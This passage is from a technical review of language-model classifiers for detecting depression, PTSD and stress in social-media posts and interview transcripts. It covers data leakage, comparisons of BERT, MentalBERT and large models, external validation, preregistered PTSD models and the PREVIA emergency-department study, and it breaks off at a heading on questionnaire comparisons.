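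The risk of leakage is higher when a dataset has many posts per person. The first eRisk depression collection has almost 600 posts per user, so a random split of posts would put practically every user in both the training and test sets. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this in their study of help-seeking by keeping each user's posts together in every round of cross-validation. In a separate test, they trained on users whose first recorded post was before 2022 and tested on 2,994 users who appeared later. Splitting users by date also shows whether a model still works as language and the user population change.

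Boulila and colleagues also tested their system on 916 posts from another Reddit collection, where it separated depression from suicidal ideation with a macro-F1 of 0.72. They think this partly makes up for the missing usernames in their main collection. But both collections come from Reddit, and without those usernames, nobody can rule out that some people's posts appear in both.

### Why the inflation ranges from 0.7 to 29 points

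For accuracy, the inflation has a simple formula. Let $\ell$ be the share of test texts with a link to the training set, $a_{\text{linked}}$ the accuracy on those texts and $a_{\text{new}}$ the accuracy on texts without a link. Then

$$\text{inflation} = \ell \times (a_{\text{linked}} - a_{\text{new}})$$

If half the test texts are linked to training texts, as in the random split by Boulila and colleagues, a classifier that gets 98% of the linked texts right but only 80% of new ones will have a measured accuracy of 89%, nine points above its accuracy on new texts. F1 also depends on the share of linked texts and the classifier's performance on each group, though it is not a simple weighted average of the two scores.

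The share of test texts that are linked to a training text limits how much leakage can raise accuracy. If 2% are linked, leakage can add at most two percentage points. The actual effect depends on the model and the input. Hammad and Rababah gave three models the same leaky data, and correcting it lowered accuracy by 3 to 29 points, depending on the model. A model can also exploit an exact copy more easily than another post by the same person, which may be about something else.

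Leakage can add at most one percentage point to the score of a classifier that gets 99% of new texts right, so a small difference between two splits doesn't prove that the data are clean. Because the possible inflation depends on how easy the task is, researchers can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount. They have to split the data again and retrain the model.

### A safe order of work

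1. Keep the author, date, thread and source of every text, and the original of every synthetic variant. Replace usernames with codes. If this information is lost when collections are merged, later checks can only guess at it.
2. Delete exact duplicates and search for near-duplicates, including across collections. Several popular datasets draw on the same Reddit forums.
3. Put all texts that share an author or an original into one group, along with their near-duplicates. If one person's post is nearly identical to another's, all the texts by both people belong together.
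4. Split the groups, not the texts, into training, validation and test sets with similar shares of each category. Check by program that no group appears in more than one set. Where dates are available, reserve a further test set of people who first appear later.
5. Only then oversample or create variants, and only in the training set. Build word lists and calculate averages for scaling from the training set as well. In cross-validation, repeat this step from the beginning in each round.
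6. Leave the test set with its original texts and its natural mix of categories. If long texts have to be cut up, combine the results so that each person or post counts once. Use the validation set to choose the model and the threshold, run the test once, and report the number of people in each category beside its F1.

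## Choosing between BERT, MentalBERT and large general models

A clean split between training and test data lets developers compare models on equal terms. Most choose between a BERT-type model, a version with extra pretraining on mental-health text, such as MentalBERT, and a large general model that works from a prompt. In published comparisons, the extra pretraining has usually improved performance slightly and sometimes reduced it. Large models can match fine-tuned ones without any labelled examples, but their ratings change with the wording of the prompt and the software that runs them.

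### MentalBERT's original results

In 2021 Ji and colleagues tested MentalBERT on eight collections of short texts, mostly from Reddit, about depression, stress, suicide risk and other conditions. They also released MentalRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa further trained on the same forum posts as MentalBERT. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with more thorough pretraining. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for four of the collections.

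| Test data | BERT | MentalBERT | RoBERTa | MentalRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRisk (depression) | 88.5 | 86.2 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| CLPsych (depression) | 62.8 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Depression posts on Reddit | 90.9 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| UMD (suicide risk) | 58.0 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 58.6 |

MentalBERT's largest gain over BERT was 3.7 points on the Reddit depression posts, or 14 more correct answers out of 406. On eRisk, MentalBERT got 14 fewer right out of 619, and on CLPsych both models got 194 right out of 300.

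RoBERTa beat MentalBERT on all eight collections. MentalRoBERTa beat RoBERTa on six of them, and its average gain across all eight was 0.6 points. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised scores by 2 to 4 points on the collections in the table, so better general pretraining helped more than mental-health text did. Ji and colleagues conclude that their models do better "in most cases", which is fair for MentalRoBERTa but not for MentalBERT. Later papers make the claim stronger. For example, *MentalMARBERT* (2026), which introduces an Arabic counterpart, states that the domain-adapted models "consistently outperformed" general ones across most tasks.

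### Medical vocabulary and forum habits

There is good reason to expect some benefit from MentalBERT's further pretraining on mental-health text. The books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT seldom mention "brain zaps", the electric-shock sensations some people get when they stop taking an antidepressant. MentalBERT keeps BERT's vocabulary, so it still splits a rare word like "sertraline" into pieces, but in its training text those pieces appeared near doses, side effects and doctors' appointments. A model could hardly learn these associations from fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled texts.

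Pretraining on mental-health forum posts also teaches a model how people write to strangers who share their condition. A patient answering a nurse's question has no reason to write that way, so the benefit of this pretraining could shrink or disappear outside the forums.

Owen, Antypas and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Early Health Care Intervention by Detecting Depression*, offer this explanation for some weaker MentalBERT results. They tried to identify Reddit users who would later report a depression diagnosis, using only posts from before the estimated diagnosis date. Their data contained no posts from mental-health communities. The next table gives F1 scores for 56 depressed users, each with three controls.

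| Posts included | BERT | MentalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 weeks before diagnosis | 0.489 | 0.525 |
| Last 8 weeks | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| Last 12 weeks | 0.543 | 0.494 |
| Last 16 weeks | 0.504 | 0.541 |
| Last 20 weeks | 0.510 | 0.524 |
| Last 24 weeks | 0.518 | 0.536 |
| All posts | 0.562 | 0.540 |

BERT leads MentalBERT by 0.049 at 12 weeks and trails it by 0.037 at 16. Chance is a better explanation for this reversal than the four extra weeks of posts, since repeated runs of the same model had standard deviations of up to 0.035. BERT's lead on all posts is no more reliable, since MentalBERT led by 0.562 to 0.546 in a larger comparison with 70 depressed users, again with three controls each. MentalBERT may therefore have no weakness that forum pretraining would need to explain.

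For screening, the models' low scores matter more than their ranking. With three controls per depressed user, flagging every user would give an F1 of 0.400. With ten controls per depressed user, which is closer to the ratio in a real forum, each model found only about one of the 70 depressed users.

### Interviews and older networks

Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews* that MentalBERT did well on transcribed speech, which suggests that pretraining on forum posts did not tie it closely to forum language. They used the participants' words from the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews; 56 participants had PTSD according to a questionnaire. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average precision over all thresholds. A random ranking would score about 0.30, the share of participants with PTSD.

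| Method | AUPRC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| MentalBERT | 0.647 | 0.794 |
| RoBERTa | 0.599 | 0.723 |
| MentalRoBERTa | 0.675 | 0.786 |
| Sentence vectors with logistic regression | 0.758 | 0.856 |
| Llama 3.1, no examples | 0.701 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3.1, two examples | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.1, written reasoning first | 0.579 | 0.705 |

This is the best published evidence here for mental-health pretraining, but it's limited. Each of the five test groups had about 38 people, about 11 of them with PTSD, and AUPRC typically varied by about 0.1 between groups.

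The highest AUPRC came from a simple method. SentenceBERT, a general model, turned each piece of a transcript into a list of 768 numbers, and logistic regression classified the average of these lists. Training sets only 769 weights instead of 110 million, which is an advantage with so few people.

All the methods had trouble separating PTSD from other distress. Among people without PTSD who had the highest symptom scores, accuracy was only 47% to 63%. MentalRoBERTa's AUPRC was 0.953 among participants with depression and 0.521 among those without it. Part of that gap is expected, because AUPRC rises with the share of cases and PTSD is more common among depressed people. Chen and colleagues still suspect that the models detect general distress.

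*Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media* (Hasan, Saquer and Zhang, 2025) compares five BERT-type models with older LSTM networks at sorting Reddit posts into six conditions and a control group. F1 ranged from 91% to 99% across categories for both BERT and RoBERTa. An LSTM with BERT embeddings and an attention layer scored 88% to 98% and trained in one hour instead of four. The labels came from forums and self-declared diagnoses. The researchers had also removed anyone active in several of the mental-health communities, which makes the categories easier to separate.

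LSTMs with older word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context, scored below 30% and often 0%. The training was more likely at fault than the vectors, because word-count models also ignore context and did well on Tang and colleagues' simpler forum task. Hasan and colleagues, however, conclude that context is indispensable.

### Models released in 2026

*Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with two current commercial models. The models sorted posts from four Reddit communities into anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal ideation.

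| Model | F1, anxiety | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a support vector machine | 0.781 | 0.719 |
| BERT | 0.824 | 0.763 |
| MentalBERT | 0.831 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, prompt only | 0.806 | 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompt only | 0.846 | 0.765 |

MentalBERT scored 0.7 points higher than BERT on anxiety but 0.8 points lower on macro-F1, even though its pretraining data included all four of these communities. Deleting the names of conditions lowered both models' anxiety scores by about 13 points. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2.2 points higher than BERT on anxiety and about the same on macro-F1. GPT-5.6-luna gave no valid label for 15% of the posts, and Huynh and Pham counted these as errors.

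Forum labels favor the fine-tuned models in this comparison, because BERT and MentalBERT could learn what people write in each community from 29,558 training posts.

Other recent results also depend on what the researchers compared. *Mental-R1* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically for mental-health assessment beat the best commercial model tested by an average of 11.9 points of weighted F1 on eight datasets; the commercial models included GPT-5. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), the open model Gemma 3, given no training examples, came within 0.05 of fine-tuned BERT at recognizing emotions linked to depression. *Enhancing Mental Health Classification with Layer-Attentive Residuals and Contrastive Feature Learning* (2026) describes a RoBERTa model that had no mental-health pretraining but still beat MentalRoBERTa. However, it was larger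 and used extra training techniques, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining.

### PTSD severity in 1,437 spoken accounts

Kaliosis and colleagues used questionnaire scores instead of forum labels. Their participants had responded to the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center and belonged to a health program for responders. Each was alone in a room and answered on-screen questions aloud for an average of seven and a half minutes. Participants also filled in the PTSD Checklist, which is scored from 17 to 85, and the models estimated that score from the transcript.

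A regression model based on RoBERTa's vectors, trained on such scores, reached a correlation of 0.421 with an average error of 8.0 points. Without examples, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.441 with an average error of 7.9 points. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had almost the same correlation (0.426) but a larger error (11.0), and the 405-billion-parameter version did no better. The other large models had lower correlations, such as 0.368 for DeepSeek-R1.

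#### Context and reasoning

The researchers varied what they told the 70-billion-weight Llama model before it gave a total score.

| Added to the prompt | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.443 | 11.0 |
| The participants' link to the attack | 0.470 | 9.7 |
| Definitions of the symptom groups | 0.463 | 10.0 |
| The usual distribution of scores | 0.452 | 7.8 |
| The interview questions | 0.412 | 12.3 |

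Telling the model that most people score between 17 and 30 cut the error by almost a third but barely changed the correlation, which isn't affected by a constant shift in the scores. Including the interview questions made both the error and the correlation worse, so adding context doesn't always help.

Asking for one total score worked better than asking for four symptom scores and adding them up (0.443 against 0.407 without extra context). Including worked examples had no consistent effect. Kaliosis and colleagues report two different correlations for GPT-5 with examples, 0.438 and 0.475, so it is unclear whether the examples helped.

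More internal reasoning helped the models built for it. At the highest reasoning setting, o3-mini's correlation rose from 0.388 to 0.422 and its error fell from 9.6 to 8.2 points, while it generated five times as many reasoning tokens. GPT-5's correlation rose less, from 0.438 to 0.451. Telling other models to think step by step gave mixed results.

#### Human raters and combined models

Two graduate students in clinical psychology estimated the questionnaire scores for 187 of the transcripts, after practicing on 70 others with the true scores revealed. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the true scores, compared with 0.45 for the RoBERTa-based model, 0.53 for Llama and 0.59 for GPT-5. Kaliosis and colleagues call the students expert raters, but both were still in training and worked under a licensed psychologist. They agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.96), so carelessness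 doesn't explain their lower correlation. GPT-5 predicted self-reported questionnaire scores better than the students did, but this doesn't show that it would diagnose PTSD better.

Averaging GPT-5's estimates with those of the RoBERTa-based model gave the best result on the full dataset, 0.565. If two sets of estimates have the same spread, correlate with the true score at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and correlate with each other at $\rho$, their average has a correlation of

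$$r = \frac{r_1+r_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

GPT-5 reached 0.52 with symptom definitions in the prompt. Combining its estimates with those of the small model, which reached 0.42, gives only 0.47 if the two models always agree, but 0.56 if their estimates correlate at 0.4. The small model is worth keeping because it makes different errors.

#### What the correlation means for one patient

A correlation of 0.441 accounts for 19% of the variance in scores. The uncertainty left in a patient's score is

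$$\sqrt{1-0.441^2} \approx 0.90$$

times what it was before anyone read the account. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points. Without the account, the 95% range is 24 points either side of the average. With GPT-5's estimate it is still 21 points either side of that estimate, so a patient rated at 40 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 19 to 61. On the same assumption, GPT-5 would put two random patients in the right order 65% of the time, and the combined model 69%.

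These estimates are more useful for groups. The quarter of participants whom GPT-5 rated highest accounted for about half of mental-healthcare spending at the next visit, a year later on average. The ratings also slightly improved predictions of later symptoms over people's own questionnaires alone (partial correlation 0.13). They were modestly better at identifying people with a recorded diagnosis of PTSD (AUC 0.75) than of depression (0.69) or anxiety (0.64).

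### Repeatability, privacy and cost

A clinic that keeps a fine-tuned BERT model and its software unchanged can expect practically the same score for the same text next year. But Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, found that none of the hosted models tested gave fully repeatable answers, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Kaliosis and colleagues warn that suppliers can also update a model without documenting the change. They recorded the exact versions and dates they used, but a clinic can't restore an old version that the supplier has withdrawn.

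Downloading a large model solves only part of this. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, scored 189 interviews with 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method, using 11 open models. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in symptom scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. Running one model in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of screening decisions.

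Two of the models had nearly identical AUCs, 0.81 and 0.80. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on a questionnaire, one model would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the other would flag 80 and miss one. Models with reasonable AUCs disagreed on an average of 40% of people, and resetting their cutoffs using 40 labelled participants reduced this to 20%. A clinic should therefore treat any change of model, prompt or software as a new test and check it on local patients.

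Running a model on the clinic's own computers protects privacy better than sending patients' narratives to a supplier, which exposes them to another organization. BERT and MentalBERT are small enough to run locally, and *Menta* (2025) describes a fine-tuned language model that runs on a phone. Larger open models can also run on the clinic's computers, but they need much more expensive hardware.

Commercial models charge for each text, so large datasets get expensive. Huynh and Pham tested theirs on 5,000 of 9,167 posts to save money. Fine-tuning avoids that charge but needs labels. With a few hundred labelled accounts, a sensible start is to compare logistic regression on sentence vectors with RoBERTa and MentalRoBERTa. MentalRoBERTa is free to download, so trying it costs little even if it doesn't improve results.

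### Explanations and the scores they accompany

Large models can give reasons for a rating, which BERT cannot do. Kaliosis and colleagues had three graduate students check 359 claims from Llama's explanations. By majority vote, 95% of the claims had support in the transcript, but 11% involved an incorrect inference.

A model's explanation may quote a patient accurately without revealing what drove the score. In Lin's experiment, reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Symptoms quoted from the narrative, such as nightmares, can't account for that change. A better check, as with topic words, is to remove the passage the explanation cites and compare the effect with that of removing an unrelated passage.

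Chen tried to make the reasoning checkable by having the model mark which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms a Reddit post showed and quote the evidence. A fixed rule then turned the count into a severity level. At least 97.7% of the quotes from the two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, appeared word for word in the posts, and results varied much less between runs than when the models reasoned freely. But on one collection, the rule rated 49 of 56 severe posts too low with either model, even with cutoffs fitted to 600 labelled posts. When the models reasoned freely and chose the level, they rated 41 or 42 too low. People mention only some of their symptoms in a post, and the count treats the unmentioned ones as absent.

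## Testing on other platforms and on patients

Most of the model comparisons so far used test texts similar to the training data. Patients in a clinic write in different circumstances and answer different questions. To find out how much this matters, developers have to test a finished classifier on writing from other groups of people.

### Held-out texts, later texts, new clinics and new platforms

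Suppose a team trains a PTSD classifier on accounts that patients gave in one emergency department in 2024. The team could then test it on any of the following.

| Test data | What is new | A fault the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accounts from the same department in 2024 | The people | The classifier memorized individual accounts |
| Accounts from the same department in 2026 | The people and the date | It relied on a passing event, such as a train crash that injured many of the 2024 patients |
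| Accounts from another hospital | The people, the staff, the questions and the mix of injuries | It relied on how one department words its intake question |
| Posts on a website | Nearly everything, often including the label | It relied on the way people talk to a nurse |

External validation means testing a finished model on people from a different source than its training data, such as another hospital or a website. Testing on the 2026 accounts, usually called temporal validation, is weaker because the department and its neighborhood stay much the same. Testing on held-out accounts from 2024 isn't external validation, however carefully the team splits the data.

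The model and its threshold have to be fixed before they are tested at a second hospital. If the team retrains the model on that hospital's written accounts, or picks a new threshold there, it has made a new classifier that has to be tested on more patients.

A classifier may score lower on new data because people express distress differently, the label means something different, or the decision threshold no longer suits the classifier's outputs. Its macro-F1 can also fall just because the share of positive posts has changed. A classifier that correctly classifies 80% of positive posts and 80% of negative ones has a macro-F1 of 0.80 if half the posts are positive, but 0.68 if 88% are.

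### From Reddit to Twitter

Hassan tested several models on four datasets labelled for stress, not for a diagnosis. The platform and the type of label vary separately across the datasets. The table gives macro-F1 for MentalBERT, a small Llama 3 model with three worked examples in its prompt, and the model that uses only stylistic features.

| Dataset | Posts | Share positive | MentalBERT | Llama 3 | Style only |
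|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, human labels | 715 | 52% | 0.801 | 0.613 | 0.739 |
| Twitter, human labels | 2,863 | 34% | 0.715 | 0.800 | 0.701 |
| Twitter, automatic labels | 6,218 | 48% | 0.418 | 0.522 | 0.504 |
| Reddit, automatic labels | 3,110 | 88% | 0.760 | 0.794 | 0.681 |

With human labels on both platforms, MentalBERT scored 0.086 lower on Twitter than on Reddit. Its scores on Twitter differed by 0.297 between the two kinds of label, more than three times as much, even though both sets of tweets came from the same collection. The worst result in the table therefore reflects the labels more than the platform.

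Hassan suggests that MentalBERT relied on words that accompany distress on Reddit but also appear in news, advertisements and general talk about mental health on Twitter. That may explain part of the drop, but the labels alone could have caused much of it. A tweet was labelled "stress" if its writer had declared a diagnosis of depression, PTSD or anxiety. Even a football score tweeted by someone who had declared PTSD would get that label, and no classifier could infer it from the tweet.

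MentalBERT's 0.418 is below the 0.50 that a coin toss would give on those tweets. A score like this usually means the classifier has put most of the texts into one category. Llama 3's flagging rate differed widely between datasets. On the human-labeled Reddit posts, it found 98% of the positives, but only by flagging about 84% of all posts. On the automatically labeled tweets, it found 20% of the positives.

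Some of the drop in performance may come from a misplaced cutoff rather than poor ranking. On the automatically labeled tweets, the style model's macro-F1 was no better than coin tossing, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.656, compared with 0.478 for a random ranking. The model still tended to score positive tweets higher than negative ones, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. A new cutoff could fix this kind of failure, although it wouldn't help a model that ranks people at random.

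MentalBERT did well when only the topic changed. The human-labeled Reddit data cover abuse, anxiety, money, PTSD and social problems. Hassan trained the models on four of these topics and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each topic in turn. MentalBERT's macro-F1 ranged from 0.772 for abuse to 0.851 for PTSD, while the style model averaged 0.685 and the vocabulary model 0.662. So MentalBERT had learned something about stress that applies across topics, at least in Reddit posts labeled by the same project.

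These results have two weaknesses. Hassan does not clearly state which posts MentalBERT was trained on before each of the four tests, so it is unclear which dataset was closest to its training data. Also, no one measured how well the people who labeled the tweets agreed with one another.

Hassan cites a 2021 paper by Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze among the evidence that classifiers trained on self-declared diagnoses or forum membership rely on surface vocabulary and perform worse on other data. Ernala and colleagues had already found in 2019 that their Twitter classifiers failed on patients with confirmed diagnoses. Testing on a second website can expose such failures, but a good result there would not show how well the classifier works on patients.

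### A PTSD model fixed in advance

*Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026, *Clinical Psychological Science*) has one of the strictest designs in this field. The researchers studied World Trade Center disaster responders and developed their models on interviews. Earlier studies of such responders used models developed elsewhere. For example, Clouston, Bromet and colleagues applied algorithms developed on social media to two weeks of daily voicemails from 174 responders.

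The researchers first built their models with data from 1,437 people who had described their lives in automated interviews. They then preregistered the finished models, meaning they put them on record before the test, and applied them to interviews with 346 other people.

Among the 346, the models' estimates correlated at 0.38 with scores on the PTSD Checklist. The AUC for a PTSD diagnosis was 0.76, compared with 0.61 for a prediction from demographics and trauma exposure.

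#### What preregistration rules out

Developers usually try many versions of a model, which may differ in the layers they use, the length of the input or the way they combine answers. If developers compare all the versions on the test group and report the best one, part of that version's lead will be due to chance.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. With 346 people and a true correlation of 0.38, the standard error of the measured correlation is

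$$\frac{1-0.38^2}{\sqrt{345}} \approx 0.046$$

If 20 versions of a model are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score among them will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value. That adds 0.09, so a team would report about 0.47 for models that really achieve 0.38. In practice, versions of one model make similar errors on the same people. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the overestimate shrinks to about 0.04, which is still large when competing methods differ by a few hundredths.

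Fixing the models beforehand removes this source of luck. It also prevents researchers from adjusting weights after seeing where the models failed, and keeps the new participants' interviews out of the training data. A preregistered analysis plan can similarly keep researchers from changing their choice of outcome or their rules for excluding participants after seeing the results, since anyone can compare the plan with the published analysis.

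The 346 people in the preregistered test were probably also responders, interviewed in much the same way as the development group. Kaliosis and colleagues, who used the 1,437 development interviews to compare large language models, report that 92.6% of those participants were men and that their average age was 58. The preregistered test is therefore good evidence that the result will hold for later members of a similar group, but much weaker evidence that it will hold for young women after an assault or for people who type their accounts into a form.

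#### How good the result is

The models lost little accuracy when tested on new people. Kaliosis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.421 on the development interviews for a RoBERTa-based model that appears to be one of the preregistered models or a close variant. The correlation in the new group was 0.38 (95% confidence interval about 0.29 to 0.47), so the drop could be due to chance.

The correlation is modest, slightly below the one GPT-5 reached on the development interviews. Like that one, it leaves most of the uncertainty about one person's score unresolved.

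If the scores of people with and without PTSD follow two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.76, a threshold that catches 80% of people with PTSD also flags 44% of people without it. At an AUC of 0.61, catching 80% would mean flagging 67% of people without PTSD. The interview therefore adds a lot to what a clinic could predict from a patient's age, sex and trauma history, but nearly half of the people without PTSD would still get a false alarm.

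An interview can reveal a person's age, job and experiences, so a model could predict PTSD from those facts without detecting any symptoms. That can't fully explain the results, because the models did significantly better than predictions from demographics and exposure alone. But a clinic would want to know whether the models predict PTSD better than a questionnaire, which takes patients a few minutes.

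The researchers also looked at spending on mental health care, which rose by $696.50 for each standard deviation increase in the models' estimates. The spending figure does not come from the symptom questionnaire, so the estimates are not merely reproducing how people fill in forms. However, spending is a rough guide to illness, since it also depends on insurance and whether people seek help.

### PREVIA in the emergency department

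The responders spoke about their lives years after the attack. PREVIA's task is harder because it must predict PTSD from an account given within a day of the injury. Mueller and colleagues published the results in *Nature Communications* on November 9, 2026.

EconoTimes' *NYU Says AI Tool Flagged All 30 Later PTSD Cases in* (2026) reports that PREVIA weighs clinical signs of risk against protective factors, such as coping skills and support from other people, and explains its assessment. Of the 145 patients, 69% were men. Clinicians made the later diagnoses with the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale, a structured interview.

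PREVIA missed only two of the 43 patients who developed PTSD, but because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is wide, from about 85% to 99%. The interval for its specificity is 50% to 69%. So PREVIA probably misses few cases, but it flags about a third to a half of the patients who will not develop PTSD.

#### What the 78.5% measures

If the 78.5% accuracy in Psychiatric News were plain accuracy, PREVIA could have raised only 29 false alarms, and its precision would have been 59% instead of the reported 50%.

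Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fits much better:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

The table compares three possible numbers of false alarms, with 41 of 43 cases found each time.

| False alarms | Precision | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 50.0% | 70.3% | 77.6% |
| 39 | 51.3% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
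| 29 | 58.6% | 78.6% | 83.5% |

If PREVIA raised 39 false alarms and someone rounded 51% to 50%, all the published figures agree to within a tenth of a point. An AUC of 0.785 would also fit the counts. Either way, 0.785 is not the share of patients PREVIA classified correctly, which was 70% to 72%.

Balanced accuracy is fairer than plain accuracy here because a rule that flags nobody would score only 50%. But it doesn't show that PREVIA's sensitivity is excellent while its specificity is mediocre.

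#### The comparison with a clinician

The two news reports describe the comparison with a human expert differently. EconoTimes, citing the university's announcement, reports that PREVIA flagged all 30 people who later developed PTSD, while a specialist emergency clinician flagged 89% of them. Psychiatric News reports that the comparison used 30 patients picked at random from the full group, and that PREVIA and the clinician were about equally accurate.

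The second version is more plausible, because no whole number of people out of 30 gives 89% (26 is 87% and 27 is 90%). A random 30 of the 145 patients would include about nine who developed PTSD, and eight out of nine is 89%. If that is what happened, PREVIA found all nine cases, one more than the clinician.

A difference of one patient is too small to show that either was better. The comparison also needs the number of false alarms on each side, because flagging every patient would also have found all nine cases. EconoTimes notes that the announcement did not include these numbers.

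#### Milder symptoms

Many people have troubling symptoms after an injury without meeting the full criteria for PTSD. When the researchers lowered the cutoff on the clinical interview to include this group, the number of cases rose from 43 to 58, and PREVIA found 52 of them.

If the flags stayed the same, PREVIA caught 11 of the 15 additional patients, who had milder symptoms. So about a quarter of the flags that were wrong for full PTSD went to these patients, and roughly 63% of all flags went to people with either level of illness. Whether flagging the milder cases should count as a success depends on what the hospital would offer them.

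#### What the test leaves open

The researchers left out severely injured patients who could not consent. Psychiatric News points out that these may be the people at highest risk, and PREVIA's accuracy for them is unknown. These patients often can't give an account either, so such a tool may be unable to help them in the first days.

The announcement, as EconoTimes reports it, does not state whether the researchers tested PREVIA on different patients from the ones they used to develop it. PREVIA combines existing language models, so it may need little or no training on patients' data, but its developers still had to choose the models, the instructions and the cutoff. If they made those choices after looking at results for the same 145 people, the published figures overstate how well PREVIA works, because a version chosen for its high score on one group of patients usually scores lower on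 new ones.

Using two hospitals helps a little, but both are in New York City, and the combined result doesn't show whether PREVIA worked equally well in each. The current version should next be tested without changes in another city, just as the preregistered study tested an unchanged model on a later group.

Only about 28% of emergency departments routinely screen for PTSD, and a third of those don't use a validated tool, according to the university's figures reported by EconoTimes. Katharina Schultebraucks, the senior researcher, told Psychiatric News that PREVIA should assist clinicians and not replace them.

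### Smaller studies of trauma narratives

PREVIA's patients had suffered many kinds of injuries, so a classifier could get some of its results by recognizing the more dangerous kinds. *Interdisciplinary approach to identify language markers for post-traumatic stress disorder* instead used interviews with 148 people exposed to the same event, the November 2015 attacks in Paris, 5 to 11 months afterward. They had similar social backgrounds and answered the same questions, so a classifier was unlikely to be able to tell who was ill from the topic of the interview.

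A psychiatrist who had only the transcripts reached an AUC of 0.72 for PTSD. A machine-learning model built on language features reached 0.69, and a standard questionnaire reached about 0.80.

With 148 people, the margin of error for each AUC is at least ±0.08, so the psychiatrist and the model may well be equally good. Their similar results suggest that the words of an interview contain limited information about PTSD, at least when the interviewer isn't asking about symptoms. People can describe a terrible night without mentioning how they have slept since. The preregistered study's AUC of 0.76 is in the same range, even though its training group was almost ten times the size of the whole Paris group.

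Children's accounts seem to be even less informative. *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives* studied 400 children aged 7 to 17 who had gone to emergency departments in the United Kingdom or South Africa after a traumatic event. A month later, they told the researchers what had happened. The researchers then used two language models and two simpler models to predict the severity of the children's PTSD symptoms. The narratives alone had limited predictive value.

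Prediction improved greatly when the researchers added the children's answers about what their memories of the event were like, and the best model then accounted for 57% of the variance in symptoms. But unwanted, vivid memories are a symptom of PTSD, so the added questions probably measure part of what the model was meant to predict. A clinic that has to ask those questions could just as well use a symptom questionnaire instead.

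*World Trade Center responders in their own words* compared the language in oral histories from 124 responders with their symptom scores for up to seven years afterwards. People whose language was more anxious tended to get worse, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who said "we" more often tended to improve, a clearer result (p = 0.014). These patterns may help researchers understand recovery, but effects of this size are a poor basis for a decision about one person.

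Accounts of childbirth are attractive for screening because maternity staff could collect them from every mother. Mass General (2024) announced a study in *Scientific Reports* that used computer analysis of short birth stories to detect PTSD after a traumatic birth. Sharon Dekel, the study's senior researcher, said that current evaluation relies on lengthy work by clinicians, and presented the stories as a possible low-cost alternative that needs more research. The method probably matters a great deal, since ChatGPT-3.5 missed most cases when researchers simply prompted it with such accounts.

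### A favorable review and its evidence

Arias de la Torre and colleagues are much more optimistic about screening for depression. In their 2026 review, they conclude that language-based models perform about as well as self-report questionnaires such as the PHQ-9. They searched five databases in August 2025 and found 644 different records, ten of which met their criteria. Six of the ten studies used only text, three used the sound of speech, and one used both.

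The reported results are high. The text models had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.95 where the studies gave one, and F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.90. The model that combined text and sound scored 0.99 on both measures, but Arias de la Torre and colleagues caution that nobody had validated it on other data.

#### Who the 3,001 people were

The ten studies covered 3,001 adults. The participant counts listed for each study add up to 3,848 because five of the studies used DAIC-WOZ or its extension E-DAIC and so included many of the same people. About 80% of the 3,001 adults came from two of the other studies, a Chinese study of depression in older adults (1,698 people) and a study of university students who used a chatbot in Romania (773).

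The Chinese study analyzed sound, so it provides no evidence about written narratives. The six text studies covered about 1,210 people, counting each person in DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC only once, and almost two thirds were the Romanian students. Three of the six used DAIC-WOZ or E-DAIC, where a classifier can predict the label from the interviewer's questions.

#### How many studies tested on another source

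The review is inconsistent about external validation. According to its results section, eight studies tested only on data from their own source. Its table marks four studies as externally validated, which would leave six. Its discussion mentions three.

The datasets listed in the table help to settle this for text. Two text studies are marked as having external validation, but one used only E-DAIC and the other used DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, which overlap. The other two marked studies both analyzed sound, which fits the count of eight. On this reading, none of the six text models was externally tested in the usual sense, on people from a different source.

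Text models can become less accurate on new data, as MentalBERT's lower score on Twitter and the failure of Ernala and colleagues' classifiers on patients show. This undermines the suggestion in Arias de la Torre and colleagues' review that text models may currently be the best choice for screening. The review observes that models using sound became clearly less accurate on external data, but the text models may look more stable only because nobody tested them on external data.

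#### The comparison with questionnaires

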